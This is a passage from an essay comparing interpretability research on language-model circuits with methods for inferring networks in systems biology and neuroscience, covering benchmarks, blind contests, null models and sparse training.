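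This account goes well beyond redescription, because a reader can use the rotation to predict what the model will do at widths that no graph has shown. However, the researchers did not explain how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, and their only account of how it chooses the next word is the feature graph. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in three open models. They found them in tasks where a model could get the quantity from individual tokens, but not in tasks where it had to combine information from many positions or work out meaning.

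### The five cases and the six tests

| Case | Clear contrast | Independent evidence for parts | Named operations | New interventions predicted | Failures explained | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | One toy network, every input |
| Indirect object | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | GPT-2 small, 15 templates |
| Dallas | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | One prompt |
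| Rhymes in Haiku | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Some poems |
| Line breaks | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Haiku, lines of 15–150 characters |

The indirect object circuit is rated "partly" for failures because it predicted the effect of repeating Mary's name but not most of the mistakes on ordinary prompts. The two graph-based cases are also weakest on failures, because a graph of one correct answer contains no failure to explain.

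### A trace of one run

Researchers who use attribution graphs can reply that some of these tests are too strict. Gurnee and colleagues describe a graph as "a kind of execution trace". Programmers use a trace to see what a program did on one run, including which values it computed and from what. They don't expect it to contain the whole program, but it can still show them exactly why that run went wrong.

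This is a good defence for questions about a single event. A doctor can explain one patient's death without a theory of all the ways the patient could have died. Similarly, the Dallas graph can explain why Haiku said "Austin" on that prompt, provided interventions on the original model have the effects the graph predicts.

Traces also help researchers find hypotheses. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaks without features and made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. They had not thought, for example, to separate the width of the line from the position in it. They identified the right variables from the features, and then found the curve. They call the extra pieces in a feature graph a "complexity tax" and regard the curve as a way to reduce it.

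In their graph of how a model computes 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They also found it active in academic citations, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960 and volume 36 appeared in 1995, so the model could predict the year by adding 36 to 59, the last two digits of the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature does the addition.

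An attribution graph is less reliable than a programmer's trace, which records the program itself, because the graph records a corrected replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a curve at one point and becomes less accurate farther from that point.

The graph also doesn't explain why attention heads attended where they did. When an 18-layer test model had to form an acronym from "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word affected the output mainly by changing attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed.

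A graph of one prompt is a hypothesis about how the model processes that prompt until someone has tested it on the original model. Its labels can make it seem to explain more than it does. For example, an arrow from a feature called "say Austin" to the word "Austin" adds little to the fact that the model answered "Austin".

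## What should circuit research borrow, and where does the comparison fail?

Researchers who find a circuit usually also choose the prompts and the score they judge it by. Biologists who infer gene networks from data have the same problem, and for years they have held contests to get an independent check.

### Blind contests

Gustavo Stolovitzky and two colleagues started DREAM, the Dialogue for Reverse Engineering Assessment and Methods, in 2006. It became a yearly competition, as *Data- and knowledge-based modeling of gene regulatory networks* recounts. In the 2010 contest, teams received tables of gene activity under many conditions and a list of transcription factors, and had to rank the possible edges from transcription factors to genes by likelihood. According to *TIGRESS*, a paper by one of the teams, the organisers kept the true networks secret. They revealed only after the deadline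 that one data set came from a simulation and others from *E. coli* and yeast.

The organisers scored the rankings against edges known from other evidence, such as a curated database of experiments on *E. coli*. *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach, Costello and colleagues, 2012) compared 35 methods and found that none was best on every network. The two with the highest overall scores came first only on *E. coli*.

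The organisers then pooled all the entries by averaging the ranks they gave each edge. The pooled network came first on the simulation, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast, which gave it the best overall score by far. Pools of methods that worked in different ways did better than pools of similar methods.

Different types of methods also made different mistakes. Correlation methods recovered feed-forward loops well but more often added a false edge to a simple chain (A → B → C). Regression methods did better on chains but missed more of the edges in real feed-forward loops. The number of motifs a biologist finds in an inferred network therefore depends partly on the inference method.

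Marbach and colleagues tested 53 new edges that the pooled network predicted for *E. coli*, and the experiments supported 23 of them. They supported 10 of 12 predictions for a regulator involved in making the building blocks of DNA, but none for a regulator that responds to the sugar rhamnose, probably because no experiment in the data used to build the network had tested rhamnose. A circuit search will similarly miss part of a mechanism if none of its prompts activate that part.

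### A benchmark for circuits

The nearest equivalent in interpretability is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*. Researchers upload their circuits for tasks such as indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the organisers score them on prompts that entrants never see. The score starts from this ratio:

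*faithfulness = (circuit's logit difference − logit difference with everything ablated) / (full model's logit difference − logit difference with everything ablated)*

A ratio of 1 means the circuit favors the right answer as strongly as the model does. Mueller and colleagues measure the ratio at circuit sizes from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that entrants can't gain an advantage by picking a convenient size. They report the ratio's average, for which higher is better, and its average distance from 1, for which zero is best.

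In 2025, three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods in a contest on this benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports no clear winner. Pooling methods again did well, but the team that did so entered only three combinations of model and task. It pooled three variants of one gradient technique with a single other method, a much less varied set than DREAM's.

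On GPT-2's indirect object task, the pooled method had the highest average faithfulness, 2.43, which means its circuits moved the preference towards the right answer more than twice as far as GPT-2 does. This is a good result for finding the parts that help with the task, but not for explaining GPT-2. Distance from 1 is a better measure for explaining GPT-2, and by that measure the pooled method was about level with the best existing methods.

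The two contests differ most in what they use as the right answer. DREAM had evidence about individual edges, while the benchmark mostly has only the model's behaviour, which many different circuits can reproduce. Averaging over methods is also riskier for the benchmark, because a pooled circuit might combine pieces of two mechanisms and match neither.

In a closer copy of DREAM, entrants would submit predictions instead of circuits. The organisers could ablate or patch parts of a model, keep the results secret, and ask entrants to predict them from their diagrams. The tests could include prompts on which the model makes mistakes and interventions that should change nothing.

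### Systems whose workings are known

Another way to check a method is to use it on something people already understand. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Lazebnik's radio inspired the study, but the chip is a more complex device. Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring map of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation accurate enough to run video games. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

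"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested neuroscience methods on a simulated chip running three video games. Removing transistors one at a time showed that 1,565 had no effect when removed, 1,560 were needed to start all three games, and the other 385 were needed for only some of them. A researcher who didn't know the chip might conclude that it has *Donkey Kong* transistors, but these transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that the game happens to need. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for inferring influences found some real connections between parts of the chip and missed others.

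The result is a warning about ablation in particular, because a part can be necessary for one behaviour and not for another without being specialised for either. But Jonas and Kording thought that removing transistors could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as a sum. Circuit researchers already choose narrow tasks for this reason. The comparison is also limited because a small team of engineers designed the chip, so a method that fails on it could still work on a system that evolved or learned.

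Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed artificial networks as a better testing ground because they are roughly similar to biological ones. But nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary trained network. One solution is Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, which turns a short program into a transformer's weights, so every part has a known job. However, Tracr gives each variable in the program its own directions in the residual stream, whereas a trained network packs many features into the same space, so a method that works on the compiled network may fail on the trained one.

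As a compromise, Mueller and colleagues trained a network to do the indirect object task with a circuit they had chosen, so they could check whether each method ranked that circuit's edges above the others. The last column of the table gives the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour (0 is best) | Recovery of the known circuit (1 is best) |
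|---|---|---|
| Patching every edge separately | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Simple gradients, average activations | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Similarity between vectors, no intervention | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |

The method whose circuits matched GPT-2 best was the worst at finding the known circuit. Two methods that matched GPT-2 poorly found the known edges about as well as the better gradient methods. The GPT-2 scores and the known-circuit scores come from different networks, and the researchers used fewer examples for the slow edge-by-edge method, so this doesn't prove that faithfulness is a bad guide, but it is a reason to test a method on known circuits before trusting its faithfulness score. One trained example is too few for that test, and its circuit is one that people thought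 of, while a language model may use circuits that nobody has thought of.

### Declaring what the graph means

Biologists agreed on the meaning of their symbols with SBGN, but circuit researchers have no such standard for edges. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a workshop paper, borrows a remedy from network neuroscience, which studies brains as graphs. It asks researchers to state a "graph contract" before they measure anything. The contract specifies:

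- what the nodes are, such as attention heads or features
- how a measured effect becomes an edge, including what happens to its sign and direction
- which prompts the graph covers
- which null model they will compare it with
- which behaviour the graph should predict

Without these details, tightly connected groups or highly connected hubs in a graph may only reflect the data processing. In one proposed study, the nodes are attention heads and the edges are the sizes of patching effects. The study compares this graph with randomised graphs that keep the order of the layers and the number of edges between each pair of layers, which avoids the null-model error in the forum's motif counts. It then tests whether the graph's structure predicts patching results on new prompts. The claim fails if the graph's structure is no different from that of the randomised graphs, or if it predicts no better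 than a simple count of components.

The paper lists eight such claims, each with a result that would count against it. One is that the most influential heads or features connect to each other more than expected by chance. The paper reports no experiments, so nobody knows yet whether any of the claims are true. A clear contract can still be a poor choice. For example, using only the size of an effect removes the difference between promoting and suppressing, and a feed-forward loop's behaviour depends on that difference.

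Even a null model stated in advance can be too weak to provide a demanding test. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* criticises neuroscientists for testing new theories against weak null models instead of the strongest rival explanation. In circuit research, that rival might be a simple rule that solves the task without using anything from the model. Hu and colleagues' principles say that researchers should revise earlier claims after each result, and a contract makes it easier to see which claim has changed.

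### What is easier in a neural network

The strongest reason to expect circuit researchers to do better than biologists is their access to the system. Olah listed the advantages over brain research in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise. They know every connection and its exact strength, while even a complete map of a brain's wiring would lack the strengths. They can switch off a neuron or edit a single weight, then restore the original network and try another change.

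Circuit researchers can also all study the same network. Neuroscientists who study mice work on different animals, and they eventually lose access to the neurons. Olah and his colleagues knew one car-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 well enough to refer to it by number. This advantage depends on companies publishing their models. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku's features because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

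At the neuroscience conference Cosyne in 2026, Olah argued that if researchers can't understand language models, they probably can't understand the brain either. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), in which an attendee describes the talk, agrees but adds that many neuroscientists want to understand animals more than intelligent systems in general.

Being able to inspect and change every part of a system is not enough to understand it. Jonas and Kording had a perfect wiring map of the chip and could change anything they liked, yet their methods did not reveal how it works. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) draws a similar lesson from neuroscience, where the activity of single neurons often fails to explain a computation. It recommends studying behaviour, wiring, groups of neurons and single neurons together.

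### Parts that depend on the method

Biologists have their own advantage because many of their parts exist before anybody draws the diagram. A biochemist can purify hexokinase, weigh it and work out its shape. Proteins can have several functions, and biologists argue about the boundaries between modules, but two laboratories that purify the same enzyme get the same molecule.

Researchers know a neural network's weights and neurons from the start, but they have to identify its features. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways to look for useful parts. Researchers can divide the network into components and then ask what each one does, or start with a concept and look for components that match it.

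Sparse autoencoders take the first approach, and the features they find can differ from one training run to the next. They may also fail to isolate the quantities a model uses. Mueller and colleagues looked for where Gemma 2 2B stores the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They replaced the candidate parts with their values from another question and checked whether the answer changed as expected. On easy science questions, it did 63% of the time with selected neurons, but only 54% with selected sparse autoencoder features. Directions they had trained for this purpose reached 76%.

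Those trained directions are an example of the second approach, which has the opposite weakness. A researcher who searches flexibly enough for a concept may find it even if the network doesn't use it. Arad and colleagues raise this concern about their contest's most flexible method, which also had some of the best scores.

Deleting one concept, such as "Texas", from a neural network is harder than deleting one gene from a cell, partly because of superposition, the sharing of neurons among many features. A cell can keep many signals apart because they use molecules of different shapes. In a neural network, the signals are numbers in the same vector, and changing one neuron may disturb many unrelated features. An intervention that changes exactly one neuron can therefore still be an imprecise way to change a concept.

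### Training, evolution and sparse weights

Biologists have reasons to expect some separation between the parts of an evolved system. Evolution proceeds through small random changes, and a mutation that improves one function may damage another if both depend on the same part. Lineages whose functions can change separately may therefore adapt more easily. An unneeded link between two genes also tends to disappear, because mutations break it and selection doesn't preserve it.

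In training, an algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights together. If one change would harm another function, other changes in the same step can compensate, so entangled parts are less of an obstacle. Ordinary training also rarely reduces an unneeded weight to exactly zero. Both make separate parts less likely in a neural network, but this is only a plausible argument. Frank (2025), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, notes that no well-developed theory predicts which differences between evolved and trained circuits are unavoidable.

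Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest studying the learning process instead of its product. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. The code helps to explain why networks learn useful features, but it does not help determine whether Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" through an intermediate step representing "Texas".

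Researchers can also train models to have simpler wiring. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models whose training forces most weights to zero, so each component has few connections. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Removing a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the model could not easily take over.

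*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can individually explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these transformers, far more than in ordinary models. But a single weight can take part in several circuits and contribute differently to each.

Sparse training weakens the objection that neural networks have no natural parts, but only for networks trained this way. To study an existing model, the OpenAI researchers train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. The sparse model then stands in for the original, so researchers have to test it as they would any other replacement model.

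### Does working well make a system readable?

Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology* supports a more optimistic view of evolved systems. Biologists have found recurring patterns with intelligible functions in cells, even though evolution does not design cells for people to understand. One explanation is that a cell has to work despite random variation in its molecules, and only a few designs can do that. Exact adaptation in bacteria, which uses integral feedback, is an example. If useful neural networks face similar constraints, researchers might find a small set of designs in them too.

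One objection to the optimistic view is that a textbook contains the mechanisms biologists have managed to understand. Its networks also include only the links biologists have detected, and complicated loops are harder to detect. Unexplained mechanisms may still be explainable, as optimists reply, but that doesn't show how common readable mechanisms are. Published attribution graphs are also biased towards successes.

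A system can also work well even when nobody can tell from its wiring what it does. Frank describes reservoir networks, whose connections are random and never change. In one example, he used 20 nodes to predict a fluctuating signal and adjusted only the formula that combined their states. The predictions were good, but nobody could have inferred the task from the connections, because he had chosen them at random. The argument from robustness is therefore strongest when a task has a strict requirement that few designs can meet, and predicting text is a much looser requirement than exact adaptation.

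### Laws and practical uses

Some researchers think circuits are the wrong level of detail. The essay *Interpretability through two lenses* compares circuit research to traditional biology, which collects mechanisms one by one, and argues for an approach closer to physics. Physicists can describe a gas by its pressure and temperature without tracking individual molecules. A similar theory of language models might explain regularities that a catalogue of circuits would miss. There is some evidence for such regularities, including studies in which networks with different designs followed similar paths during training.

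A commenter on the essay argued that a variable is valuable only if people can use it to steer a model with little effort and predictable results. If one rhyming sentence can get a model to break its rules, an average over millions of parameters will probably not show why. The essay concedes that its approach may not lead to practical tools as directly as circuits do. But the two approaches can be combined. In the work on line breaks, an attribution graph led researchers to a simple geometric rule.

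People who want interpretability for safety have good reason to judge it by its uses. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, attributes many of the risks of AI to nobody understanding how these systems work inside. But steering a model successfully does not show that a diagram is right. A practical test should also compare the diagram with methods that take less work. Two teams could look for the same hidden fault in a model, one using its circuit graphs and the other using only its inputs and outputs. The graphs would have practical value if the first team found the fault more often or sooner.
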